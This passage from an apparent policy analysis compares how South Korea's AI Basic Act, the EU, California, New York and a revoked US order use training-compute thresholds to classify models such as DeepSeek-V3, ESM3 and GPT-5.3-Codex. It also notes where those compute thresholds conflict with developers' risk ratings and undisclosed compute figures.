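South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The South Korean government took the US figure into account when setting it. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three criteria for the Act's "large-scale advanced AI systems": training compute above the threshold, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Operators must identify, assess and reduce the risks of these systems.

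| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | ESM3 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: large-scale advanced AI | No | No | No | No, in the government's view | Unclear | Possibly |

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Compute alone can't explain this, because Epoch AI had already put Grok-3 well above 10^26 FLOP, an estimate it grades as high-precision. Officials may accept only figures that developers disclose, or they may have thought that Grok-3, almost a year old by then, was no longer state of the art. They may also have relied on the condition about fundamental rights. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that likewise combined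 the compute threshold with further risk-based criteria.

Astra's compute is probably high enough and its technology is clearly advanced, so whether the rule covers it would depend on whether the government decides the model could broadly affect fundamental rights. Outsiders can't predict that decision from a number.

The threshold has had little practical effect so far. The government is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least the first year. After that, according to Jie, it can fine a company only for ignoring an order to correct a breach, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300). On 24 August the notice on how to carry out the safety duty was still a draft, and BSA (2026), a software industry group, asked the ministry to postpone it until work on revising the Act was finished.

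South Korea has also adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations used in California and New York, but as one condition among several. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations would be below the compute threshold in all three places but five times the EU's threshold.

### Where the classifications conflict

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case of a capable model below a compute threshold. It roughly matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about eleven times as much as V3. The EU therefore presumes that those two models pose systemic risk but does not presume this of V3, even though anyone can download and modify it.

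The elevenfold difference is uncertain because Epoch AI estimated the compute of both closed models from their test scores. This method would overestimate the compute of a model that was trained unusually efficiently. However, the reported training costs also suggest a difference in the same direction. DeepSeek puts the chip rental for training V3 at $5.6 million, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train.

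GPT-5.3-Codex may be a similar case at the higher threshold. OpenAI treats it as High for hacking, but California doesn't count it as a frontier model if its training took less than 10^26 operations. In that case, OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if Astra or an earlier model passed 10^26, but the duties for each frontier model, such as publishing basic facts about it, wouldn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

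Some models are also above a threshold without having a high company rating. Llama 3.1 405B is one, but Meta had no ratings when it released the model. GPT-4.5 is better evidence because OpenAI tested it and rated it only Medium, even though it was well above the EU threshold. A larger training run also doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 4 Behemoth used 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and notes that it didn't clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

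Of all the rules in the comparison, only Biden's revoked order clearly applies to ESM3. The order would also have covered xTrimoPGLM-100B, an earlier protein model that exceeded its biological threshold sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. A general compute threshold won't replace that rule soon. When Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, it found none. Leaving specialised biological models to their developers may be reasonable if the models pose little danger, but none of the current rules requires anyone to check.

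Outsiders have the most trouble classifying the models that matter most. Compute is public for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and ESM3, none of which has a company rating, but developers haven't disclosed it for the three models to which they applied stronger safeguards. California's required disclosures don't help much, because companies publish the same basic facts about non-frontier models.

Anthropic and OpenAI could settle all four "unclear" entries in the main table by saying whether each model exceeded 10^26 operations. Competitors would learn much less from that than from an exact figure, and Anthropic has already done it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
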